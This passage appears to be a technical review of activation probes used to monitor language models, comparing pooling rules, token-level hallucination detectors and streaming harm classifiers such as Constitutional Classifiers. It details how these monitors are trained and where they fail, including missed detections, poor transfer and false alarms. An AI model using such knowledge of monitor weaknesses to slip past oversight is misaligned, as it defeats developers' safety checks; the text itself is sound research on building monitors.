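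Because q and v depend on each other, the training problem is no longer convex, so different random starting points can produce different probes. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) train three copies of their attention probe and average the scores.

Rare positives make the query harder to learn. Suppose the probe has learned only how common positives are, and assigns every text that probability, p. In a balanced set of 1,000 texts, y − p is 0.5 for each of the 500 positives, for a total of 250. If only 10 texts are positive, y − p is 0.99 for each, for a total of 9.9. The positives' total weight in the query's gradient is then about 25 times smaller.

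Negative examples cannot make up for this, because they contain no examples of the tokens the query should attend to. They only push the query away from tokens that v wrongly scores high, which helps to prevent false alarms. Giving each positive text more weight in the loss restores the size of the positive texts' contribution to the gradient, and some optimisers rescale small gradients anyway, but the direction of that contribution still comes from 10 texts. If 6 of them mention the same company, the query may learn to attend to the company.

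### Comparisons in which attention did well

McKenzie and colleagues compared last-token, mean, maximum, rolling-mean, softmax and attention probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe three times on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o and labelled as high- or low-stakes. They then tested the probes on six datasets of other kinds, including real conversations, medical notes and mental health posts.

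Attention, softmax and mean did best and differed only slightly. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, and softmax scored slightly higher on the test data. Using only the last token consistently did badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and only the three best rules take every token into account. The maximum and the rolling mean came close to those three on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to judge the stakes.

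This is stronger evidence against using the last token than for using attention. It is also partly a test of transfer, because the probes were trained on single messages and tested on conversations with several turns, where the final token may have been of a different kind. Learned weights didn't solve the false-alarm problem either, since even the best probe here had only the 43% detection rate given earlier. The mean did best with little training data, as the analysis of the query would predict. However, the softmax probe also needed more examples, even though it has no separate query.

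EleutherAI's study covered many more classification tasks but used much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. The mean generally beat the last token on its main group of datasets, which came from an earlier project called MOSAIC and included jailbreak detection, banking queries and news topics. The last token generally did better on a second group, from a project called Neurons in a Haystack.

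Attention probes were usually about as good as whichever fixed rule suited the data. They beat averaging on most MOSAIC datasets with eight heads, but results with one head were mixed. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. On the Neurons in a Haystack datasets, even one head improved on averaging, but eight heads were not clearly better than using the last token.

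A more flexible probe can do worse on held-out data than a simpler one that it could match in principle. An attention probe with a large enough position bias is equivalent to a last-token probe, but training has to find that setting. In this experiment, it had 500 steps to do so while also fitting the queries and values.

If EleutherAI had trained every probe with AdamW, its study would have overstated the benefit of attention. It used AdamW for the attention probes, but the mean probes did better with LBFGS, an optimiser well suited to small convex problems. Attention probes with eight heads beat the AdamW-trained mean probes every time, but beat the LBFGS-trained ones only most of the time.

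Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReLope*, found that attention had a more consistent advantage over the last token in models that answer questions about images. Their probes predict whether a small model's answer will be correct, so that a system can send difficult questions to a larger model. Attention beat the last token in 12 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a dataset of everyday questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.841.

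Most of that gain depended on the images. When Zeng and colleagues replaced each image with a caption, attention and the last token both scored 0.853. An image adds many tokens, so the last token may not contain all the relevant information. The advantage also shrank when they trained on four datasets and tested on a fifth. Attention then gained at most 1.4 points, and on one dataset it was marginally worse. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) also supports attention, reporting lower training accuracy for mean-pooled probes.

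*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) reports the largest gains. It compares three ways of combining tokens to classify toxic prompts: fixed pooling, a scoring gate similar to a one-head attention probe, and multi-head self-attention. Self-attention lets the tokens exchange information before the classifier pools them, so it is closer to adding a small new layer to the model than to taking a weighted average. The table gives each method's F1 score on the ToxicChat dataset, in percent. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic.

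| Model | Fixed pooling | Scoring gate | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.5 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77.4 | 79.2 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 80.9 | 83.8 |

The ranking was the same for Llama probes trained on one safety dataset and tested on another, with scores of 53.3, 64.8 and 72.9.

It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from choosing tokens. The gate limits its scores to between −1 and 1, so no token can count more than about 7.4 times as much as another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, none can get more than 7% of the weight, which is a fairly mild adjustment to the mean. Some of the gap probably reflects the choice of layers, because Meyoyan and Del Corro also use the gate to combine the model's layers, while fixed pooling treats informative and uninformative layers alike. Self-attention also has about 35 million trainable parameters on the Llama model,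 compared with 100,000 for the gate and 3,000 for fixed pooling.

### Comparisons in which the average did as well or better

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested how changes in the data affect probes that estimate how reliable a model's answers are. Each probe is a small neural network that reads activations from a middle layer. They varied which tokens the probe reads and averaged the results over two models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and three question-answering datasets.

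Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, is based on the quality of the answers that remain as those estimated to be least reliable are discarded. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The last column below averages scores under two kinds of distribution shift. In the milder kind, the training data come from a mixture of other datasets, some with the same task, and in the more severe kind, they come only from different tasks.

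| Tokens read | Same kind of data | Different task | Average of both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of response | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Last token of response | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Random token of response | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Last token of prompt | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average of prompt and response | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On data like the training data, probing the last response token and probing the average worked almost equally well. On a different task, the last token was much less useful and did worse than a random token. The last token's advantage over a random one therefore seems to depend on features specific to the training data, perhaps how answers to that kind of question tend to end.

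Averaging was more robust than using any single position, but still not very robust. On short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own response scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma without any training, and the averaging probe scored well below this whenever the data changed. The table has no attention probe, so it doesn't show whether learned weights transfer better or worse than equal ones.

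In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested attention in a setting where it failed. They wanted to move probes from one model to another, so they made activations comparable by replacing each one with a list of its angular distances to 600 example texts, called anchors, which every model had processed. They then trained the probes on 600 prompts from one of two datasets to predict whether a model's response was unsafe.

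A one-head attention probe consistently did worse than a linear probe on the mean over tokens, with large gaps in AUROC, both on the model it was trained on and when transferred to another. Bakker and Louizos suspected that a shortage of positive examples was the cause. In one dataset, between 2.0% and 6.6% of responses were unsafe for five of the six models, so a training set of 600 would have had roughly 12 to 40 positives. That few positives provide little signal for learning which tokens make a response unsafe.

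Giving the two classes equal weight helped the attention probe substantially, which supports this explanation. It gave no overall benefit to the linear probe on the mean, but the balanced attention probe still did worse than the linear probe overall. Its AUROC came close on one dataset when the probes were moved between models, but it remained clearly worse on the other dataset, on the original model, and in the share of unsafe responses caught at a low false positive rate. Ten times stronger regularisation didn't close the gap. On the first dataset, attention nearly matched the mean for short responses and fell behind on longer ones, where each token starts with a smaller share of the gradient.

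The result applies to those unusual features. When Bakker and Louizos trained attention probes on ordinary activations from the same models, the probes did about as well as averaging. Combining attention with anchored features caused the failure, but the experiments don't identify why.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used even fewer positive examples, from one to 150. They trained probes to detect spam with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. In one condition they used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and in the other they used all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty.

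With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. They also raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC hardly changed. The benefit also didn't transfer reliably. When the spam probes classified text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives slightly lowered the detection rate.

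Attention probes were an exception to the general pattern. On the spam task, they had lower AUROC with the imbalanced data, and they often caught a high share of spam at the 1% rate after balanced training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the classes equally when training the linear probes but appear not to have done so for the attention probes. Even so, the result fits what Bakker and Louizos found. Abundant negatives help a probe that only has to learn a direction, but without weighting they can overwhelm a probe that also has to learn which tokens to attend to.

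More positive examples would help more than any weighting. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives with this synthetic spam improved the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number of positives ten or twenty times made results worse, possibly because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

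### The tokens that enter the pool

The choice of tokens to pool can matter more than the rule for pooling them. Stacey and colleagues found that adding the prompt to an average over the response lowered the score on familiar data from 0.58 to 0.33, a much larger difference than between using the average and using the last token. Bajwa and Poesio had a similar problem with template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training data. They removed these tokens from the detection mask because they were the same in both classes and diluted the average.

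An attention probe can learn to ignore irrelevant tokens. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, averaging all text and image tokens scored 0.729, and using the last token scored 0.820. Their attention probe starts with a query near zero, which makes it close to a plain average, but it reached 0.841 after training. A designer who knows which tokens are irrelevant can get some of the same benefit by leaving them out, which requires no training examples.

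Averaging can also add an unwanted effect of length. Some probes compare two versions of a text, such as a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No". The activations before the final token are identical, so they cancel when the probe takes the difference. For a text of L tokens,

difference of means = (difference at the last token) / L

Averaging adds no information here and only makes the difference smaller for longer claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 statements, where the mean-token and last-token differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Switching from the mean to the last token raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by 0.022. On one set of true and false statements, the switch also reduced the share that the probe called true from 66% to 55%.

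### Which rule suits which case

The last token is a good choice when every text ends in the same way and the ending forces the model to bring the relevant information together, as in the "Yes" and "No" pairs. It works better in later layers. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the average over text tokens scored 0.673 at layer 4 and the last token scored 0.642. At layer 20, the average scored 0.772 and the last token 0.818, presumably because the model had moved more of the information to the end by then. The last token is a poor choice if the probe will be used on texts that end differently from those in training.

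The mean is the safest default for a property present throughout a text, especially with few labelled examples or when the test data may differ from the training data. It also suits measuring how much of something a text contains. If concept sentences score 2 and other sentences score −2, a ten-sentence paragraph with three concept sentences averages −0.8 and one with six averages 0.4, while the maximum is 2 in both cases. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of this kind from sentences about companies' environmental and social conduct. Their probe's average score tracked the number of relevant sentences better than a rival method did.

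The maximum makes sense when one phrase is enough to decide the label, texts are of similar length and a missed case is worse than a false alarm. A rolling mean or moving average is preferable when the evidence is likely to span several consecutive tokens, because isolated words then cause fewer false alarms. The softmax rule has a single adjustable number that moves it between the mean and the maximum. In McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, it did as well as attention with half as many weights to train.

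An attention probe is worth trying when a designer has thousands of labelled texts, many of them positive, and cannot easily specify in advance which tokens matter. It can help most where some tokens change the meaning of others, because only its query can give weight to a token that v scores low. It is better to start with several heads than with one. The baseline should be a mean-pooled probe with the same detection mask and an optimiser that suits it.

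The differences between pooling rules are often too small to matter. Hazenoot and colleagues got their best result with the last token on one topic and with the entry-by-entry maximum on two others, but most of their probes were within about a percentage point of each other. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in the same model, and found that the best rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

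Trying several rules takes little compute, because a designer can store the activations once and reuse them. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on one GPU to train a probe this way. Finding suitable data for choosing between the resulting probes is harder. If Stacey and colleagues had tested only on familiar data, they would have seen scores of 0.58 and 0.57 and had no reason to prefer the average to the last token.

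## Probes trained on a label for each token

A pooled probe learns from one label per text, so training never checks its scores for individual tokens. If tokens or short spans have their own labels, the probe can learn where a property appears, and researchers can measure whether it locates the property correctly. Researchers mainly use these labels to detect invented facts, because a model can easily get a person's profession right and their year of birth wrong in the same sentence.

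Token labels also provide more training examples. A response of 500 tokens supplies 500 labels instead of one, although they carry much less information than 500 independent labels because neighbouring tokens share a topic and usually a label. Labelling tokens is laborious, since someone has to check every fact in the response. sAwMIL and some monitors for long texts avoid this work by learning token scores from whole-text labels.

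### Entities instead of claims

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. The probes score each token as the model writes it.

Earlier fact-checking systems for long responses mostly split a response into short claims and searched for evidence on each one. But a claim often doesn't match a continuous run of tokens in the response. From "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes", such a system might extract "Marie Curie was born in 1867", which joins separate parts of the sentence and adds "was". The system also has to wait for the sentence to end. An entity, such as a name, date, place or citation, is a continuous run of tokens, so its label applies directly to those tokens and a probe can score them as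 they appear.

The disadvantage is that many errors are relational, meaning that a sentence connects real entities falsely. Obeso and colleagues dealt with some of these by judging each entity in context, so a real year counted as an error if it was wrong for the event. When no single entity was wrong, the labelled span was sometimes a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Most spans were short, with a median length of 5 tokens.

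### Labels from web search

To obtain text with enough errors, Obeso and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 prompts about specialised topics, notable people, court cases and academic literature. They asked models to answer with as many specific details as possible.

Claude 4 Sonnet then copied out the entities in each response and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The model occasionally produced a span that wasn't in the response, so the procedure discarded any span that did not match the text exactly.

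Obeso and colleagues counted entities as hallucinated when there was insufficient information to verify them. The probe's target therefore differs slightly from falsehood, since a correct page number from an obscure journal can get the same label as an invented one.

### The loss

The probe is a linear classifier applied to a layer 95% of the way through the model (layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B). The probe gives each token i a probability p_i that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity.

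The training loss combines a per-token term with a span-maximum term. Writing CE for the cross-entropy loss, it is

loss = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i CE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s CE(y_s, max p_i over the tokens in span s)

The per-token term covers every token in the response. Token i has weight c_i and label y_i, which is 1 inside a hallucinated span and 0 elsewhere. The span-maximum term covers only the labelled spans and compares each span's label with the highest token score in that span.

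The phrase "born in 2002" shows why the per-token term isn't enough. Suppose the year is wrong and the tokens are "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only the last token is an error, but all four have the label 1. A probe that singles out the error might score them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Its per-token losses are 2.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1, for a total of 6.3. A probe that scores every token 0.9 has a total loss of 0.4, so the per-token term favours flagging "born" and "in" as well.

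Those labels are also impossible to learn. The activations at "born", "in" and "20" don't depend on later tokens, so they would have been identical if the model had gone on to write the correct year, 2001, but their labels would have been 0. At these positions, a probe can at best estimate how often such a phrase turns out wrong.

The span-maximum term uses only the highest score, 0.9, so the loss for the span is 0.1. If the span had been correct, the same scores would have given a loss of 2.3. One high-scoring token is enough to give a hallucinated span a low loss, while a correct span has a low loss only if all its tokens score low.

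The span-maximum term would work poorly on its own at the start of training, because it trains the probe on only one token per span, and that token is arbitrary before the probe has learned anything. If it happened to be "born", training would raise its score further. Obeso and colleagues therefore start with ω at 0, so that every token contributes, and raise it to 1 during training.

The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside labelled spans and 1 for the rest. In a 500-token response with 50 entity tokens, this raises the entity tokens' share of the total weight from 10% to 53%. Without this weighting, the probe could get a low loss by giving nearly every token a low score. The lower weight on other tokens also means the probe is penalised only lightly for flagging an error that the labelling model missed.

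By the end of training, ω is 1 and the per-token term has disappeared, so nothing in the loss directly discourages high scores outside the labelled spans. The main evaluation doesn't count these false alarms either. It takes the highest score within each labelled entity, then measures how well those maximums separate hallucinated entities from supported ones. A good result means the probe can judge an entity once something else has located it.

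Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, labelled each token as the beginning of a hallucinated span, inside one, or outside, so that probes would learn to detect where an error starts. They compared a neural network that classifies each token separately with larger classifiers that process the whole sequence and learn which labels can follow which.

Finding the beginning was hard, partly because only 2.4% of tokens had that label in the test set for SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The token-by-token network found 39% of the beginnings, and 32% of the tokens it flagged were correct. The most elaborate classifier found 23%, and 54% of its flags were correct. It was no better overall, and it is less suitable for use while the model is writing because it also needs the tokens that come after the one it is labelling.

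### Results on long answers, short answers and mathematics

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with several measures of the model's uncertainty, including semantic entropy. To compute it for an entity, they cut the response off just before the entity and had the model write 10 continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped together continuations with the same meaning. If p(c) is the share in group c, the semantic entropy is

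H = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c)

If all 10 continuations give the same year, H is 0. If five give one year, three give another and two give a third, H is 1.03. High values suggest that the model is guessing.

They also trained a stronger version of the probe with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to the layers below the probe. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test data | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
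|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Semantic entropy probably does badly on long answers because a sentence can continue truthfully in many ways. After "She was born in", one continuation may name a town and another a year. The measure then indicates uncertainty, even though the model may have learned both facts. It also misses errors that the model makes consistently.

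The linear probe did not always score highest. With Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities beat it on trivia, by 0.94 to 0.92. Semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the probe on mathematics.

Even the better probe would miss many errors. On long factual answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, it caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false positive rate, compared with 65% for the linear probe. Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped Llama-3.3-70B and declined to answer whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy on the attempted questions rose from 28% to 50%, but the share attempted fell from 76% to 19%, so the system gave less than half as many correct answers.

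Adapters change the model's activations, so they can change what it writes. When Obeso and colleagues trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B without limiting these changes, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 71% to 63%. Penalising changes to its next-token probabilities prevented this drop while keeping almost all the gain in detection. A linear probe avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model.

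Short trivia answers are much cheaper to label than long answers, but probes trained only on trivia did not transfer well to long text. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, they scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long text than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. On trivia, probes trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. The trivia data was unusually clean because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. Long answers contain many facts that fall between these extremes.

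The transfer to mathematics is more surprising because the probes had no mathematical training data. A solution has no obvious entities, so its score was the highest score of any token in it. Longer solutions tend to score higher under this rule, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so some of the 0.86 may reflect length. The highest next-token entropy in the solution has the same bias but reached only 0.69, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result. A baseline using length alone would show how much it contributes.

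### Errors in the labels

A human annotator independently checked 50 of the labelled entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

In a larger audit, Obeso and colleagues had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversation, then insert 904 factual mistakes into 100 of these texts. The labelling procedure caught 729 of the mistakes, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every inserted mistake that it extracted as an entity, and missed the other 175 because it didn't extract them.

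Missed mistakes count as ordinary background tokens in training and are absent from the evaluation, so the AUROC does not measure them. False alarms put true entities in the hallucinated class, which affects the AUROC directly.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 entities, of which 200 are false. If all 200 are labeled as hallucinated, along with 15.8% of the 800 true ones, then 326 entities have that label, 126 of them wrongly. A probe that ranked every false entity above every true one, but ordered the true ones at random, would have an AUROC of 0.81 against these labels. If half of the entities were false, its AUROC would be 0.93.

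The measured values of 0.87 and 0.90 may therefore understate how well the probes detect falsehood. They could also overstate it, because labelling mistakes are probably not random. If Claude tends to reject true but obscure entities, and the probe gives obscure entities high scores, the probe's scores will match Claude's labels even though both are wrong. Relabelling 224 responses with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, raised the AUROC by about 0.01. This suggests the labels are consistent, but related models may make the same mistakes. A larger set of human labels that includes obscure true entities would be a better test.

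### Errors in another model's text

A probe trained on one model can also detect errors that another model wrote. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters for each of five models, then had each model read the others' responses. AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text.

The probe in this test uses activations from the model reading the text, so it has no access to the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Its success shows that much of the signal is available without the writer's activations. That signal might come from the reading model's own knowledge of the facts, or from general signs of doubtful text, such as an obscure subject, a suspiciously exact number or a long academic citation.

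A model's private uncertainty also isn't a memory of having hesitated. If a model reads its own response after the same prompt, it produces the same activations as when it wrote the response, apart from rounding. Anything private must come from its weights, such as how well it learned a particular fact. Several tests could separate such knowledge from general signs:

| Test | If the probe relies on the model's knowledge | If it relies on general signs |
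|---|---|---|
| Give the same text to a model that knows the fact and one that doesn't | Scores differ | Scores are similar |
| Replace a correct entity with a wrong one that is equally common and specific | Score rises | Score hardly changes |
| Train a classifier on visible features of the text | It does worse than the probe | It does about as well |

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the first test. They used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own activations or another model's. Both probes read the end of the question, before any answer. On complete test sets, a model's own activations generally gave no clear advantage. However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal about one model's success also predicted the other's.

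On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes predicted a model's correctness about 5% better from its own activations than from the other model's on all the factual datasets. Its own activations had no advantage in mathematics. This is good evidence for some private knowledge of facts, but the 5% probably exaggerates its value. The probes were trained on all the questions, where one model's success was a useful clue that the other would succeed too. On this subset, one model's success always means the other failed, so part of the gap comes from the probe on the other model's activations doing worse than it would with no clue.

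*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) supports the other explanation for ordinary written answers, where a classifier using ten features of the visible text did at least as well as probes on the activations. In another test, similar to the second one in the table, a model is given a description of an ant's moves on a grid, followed by a proposed final position. The wrong positions are correct answers to other problems, so a classifier given only the proposed position scores 0.50, no better than guessing. A probe scored 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly work out, and 0.58 on long ones. Probes can therefore detect some of what a model has computed when the text of the proposed answer gives no clue to whether it is correct.

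Gupta and Buscaldi also found that a model processing another model's text could locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that generated the text, even when the generating model was larger. They tested only small models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

Together, these results suggest that the probes of Obeso and colleagues rely mainly on information that another capable model could also extract from the text, and to a lesser extent on the particular model's own knowledge. The training data encourages this, because the main probes for the two Llama models were trained on responses by all five models, so a signal that worked only on a model's own text would have been less useful. The adapters may add to the effect, since they can make the reading model better at recognising doubtful text. Repeating the cross-model test with plain linear probes, and on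 facts that only one of the two models has learned, would give clearer evidence.

### More flexible probes

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) also probes activations, but with a small neural network instead of a linear classifier. It uses the labelled responses of Obeso and colleagues. Its loss combines the scores in each span with softmax weights instead of taking the maximum, and penalises the probe for giving high scores to too many tokens.

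On long factual answers, the network raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95, and on trivia from 0.83 to 0.92. On medical answers, the linear probe did slightly better, with 0.96 against the network's 0.95. These figures are for individual tokens instead of whole entities, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones. Removing the span term lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 but lowered detection at a 10% false positive rate by 17 percentage points, so the term is worth keeping in a monitor that must avoid false alarms.

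The paper's numbers may be unreliable. Its accuracy figures are identical to its AUROCs to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a mistake. Liang and Wang describe the language model as frozen, but their loss penalises changes to the model's output, and removing that penalty lowered the AUROC by 0.02. A frozen model's output cannot change, so the penalty should have had no effect. Some of the experiments may have trained adapters as well, in which case the gain doesn't come from the network alone.

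### Finding an entity before judging it

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) address how to find the entities, a step missing from the evaluation by Obeso and colleagues. They apply two probes to the activations of Gemma-3-12B. The localisation probe, a four-layer transformer, predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. This can separate two adjacent entities, which an inside-or-outside label would merge. An attention probe with 16 heads then reads all the entity's tokens and estimates whether the entity is hallucinated.

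This division also avoids the problem with "born in 2002". The label applies to the whole span, and the attention probe can learn to put most of its weight on the year. The drawback is a short delay, because the second probe can't run until the entity is complete.

The training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted about 5 million entities and checked each one twice using web search. When Gemini's own spans marked the entities, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In use, the localisation probe had to find the spans, and the activations came from a further-trained version of Gemma. At a fixed threshold, 85% of the entities the system flagged were hallucinated, but it caught only 56% of all hallucinated entities. Because the measures differ, these results don't show how much the extra step reduced performance. They do show that an AUROC on entities marked in advance is a poor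 guide to how many errors a complete system will find.

Prasad and colleagues used this system to prompt the model to correct or withdraw doubtful statements, and used two more probes to reward good corrections during training. With the monitoring system running, the final model produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the model making fewer errors unaided. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting corrections into the response, which made later text more accurate.

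### A separate detector for each token

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also score each token, but they use separate models instead of probing the one that wrote the text. They train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to read finished responses and mark errors in reasoning. These detectors don't receive the generating model's activations, so they can check text from models whose internals are not available.

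Four other language models labelled the training data by quoting the passages they identified as wrong. Only 64% of the quotations matched the original text exactly, so o4-mini, one of the four, tried to correct the rest, which raised the share to 98%. Min and colleagues then combined the four sets of labels, giving more weight to models whose labels agreed most with those of stronger models on a small validation set. Human reviewers rated the evaluation labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5.

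On 500 mathematics problems, the smallest detector had a token-level F1 score of 64 on incorrect solutions, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a much larger model that reasons in words before answering. The 8-billion-parameter detector scored 65. All of these solutions came from GPT-4o-mini, which also wrote the training solutions. On solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest detector's score fell to 41, and on Gemini's computer programs it fell to 22.

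Adding code and text from Gemini to the training data raised the score on those programs to 68, but the score on Gemini's mathematics only to 42. Different models evidently make different mistakes, and training on more varied examples doesn't always help a detector find them.

The detector's success in mathematics is consistent with the finding of Ashuach and colleagues that a model's own activations had no advantage there. A detector can often find a mistake in a calculation by checking it against the lines above. A wrong year of birth usually doesn't contradict anything else in the text, so detecting it depends more on what the detector has learned. Activations from the model that generated the text are therefore more likely to improve detection of factual errors than of calculation errors, but none of these studies compares a probe and a separate detector on the same text with the same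 labels.

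## Monitoring long texts and text as it is generated

A monitor that can stop a harmful response partway through has to score every token, as detectors of invented facts do. Harm is harder to label token by token than a factual error such as a false date, because dangerous instructions consist largely of ordinary words such as "heat" and "filter". *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two attempts to automate the labelling. The first marked a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored model gave it very different probabilities. The second had GPT-4o-mini make a response harmless by deleting words, and marked the deleted words as harmful. A manual check found neither method reliable enough.

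Developers often train monitors with one label per text. This causes problems at the start of a harmful text, which is labeled harmful before anything harmful has appeared. Long texts pose a separate problem because a short harmful passage may barely change the pooled score.

### Two texts with the same opening

Suppose two responses share their first 100 tokens, all of them harmless. One then gives dangerous instructions and has the label 1, while the other stays harmless and has the label 0. Because attention is causal, the probe gives the shared opening the same scores in both. If training compares the score p at every token with the label of the whole text, each token of the opening adds

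−log p − log(1 − p)

to the loss, which is lowest at p = 0.5. More generally, if a share r of the training texts with this opening are harmful, the loss is lowest at p = r.

The value r is the correct forecast of how the text will turn out, but the monitor has to decide whether to stop the text now. The harmful text also raises the scores of harmless tokens during training, and because a linear probe has only one direction, this affects its scores everywhere else.

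Harmful responses usually begin with harmless text. *Kelp* (2025) used a language model to find the first harmful word in each harmful response, and that word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of responses.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where a fine-tuned language model scored the output of Anthropic's model Claude. They replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far, the cumulative maximum. This matches how the monitor works in use, since it cannot undo a decision to stop a response.

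The cumulative maximum lowers the score of a shared opening but doesn't bring it to zero. Let the opening have P tokens and each continuation C tokens. In the harmless text, a score of p on the opening now counts at all P + C positions, because later scores cannot undo it. In the harmful text, the continuation can rise above p, so only the P positions of the opening matter. The loss is then

−P log p − (P + C) log(1 − p)

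which is lowest at p = P/(2P + C). If the opening makes up half of each text, this is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Each maximum trains the classifier on only one token, as does the span-maximum term for hallucinated entities, so Sharma and colleagues phased the maximum in over the first three quarters of training.

### Weighting the loss by the score

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a linear probe on Claude's own activations that scores the response in the context of the user's message. Their training method first averages the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

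z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})/16

It then compares every average with the label of the whole exchange, but gives high averages more weight in the loss:

loss = Σ_t a_t CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy loss. A small τ concentrates the loss on the highest averages, and a very large τ weights all positions equally. The experiments used τ = 1.

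If the first 100 averages of a harmful text are −3 and the last 20 are 3, ignoring the gradual change in between, equal weights give a loss of 2.55, nearly all of it from the opening. With softmax weights, the opening gets only 1.2% of the total weight and the loss is 0.09, so the probe can score the opening as harmless and still have a low loss.

In a harmless text, the same softmax weights increase the loss from a false alarm. If 119 averages are −3 and one is 3, the loss is 0.07 with equal weights and 2.4 with softmax weights. This weighting suits a monitor that stops a response the first time its score gets too high.

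The formula also shows how training reaches this result from a probe that gives every token the same score. At first the weights are equal, so the harmful text raises the shared opening's score as much as the harmless text lowers it. Meanwhile, the score of the harmful continuation rises and that of the harmless one falls. The harmful continuation then gets most of the weight in its text, while the opening gets most of the weight in the harmless text because it now has the highest score there. From then on, the harmless text lowers the opening's score more than the harmful text raises it.

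Weighting by the absolute value of the score would not work, because an opening confidently scored as harmless would count as much as the harmful passage. The method also differs from softmax pooling, which uses the weights to combine token scores into one score for the text. Here the weights apply only to the loss, so each position keeps a score that the monitor can use while the model is writing.

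Averaging over 16 tokens limits the effect of a stray token but adds a short delay. If the raw scores jump from −3 to 3, the average becomes positive at the ninth harmful token. In use, the monitor replaces the sliding average with an exponential moving average. Cunningham and colleagues didn't try the exponential moving average in training.

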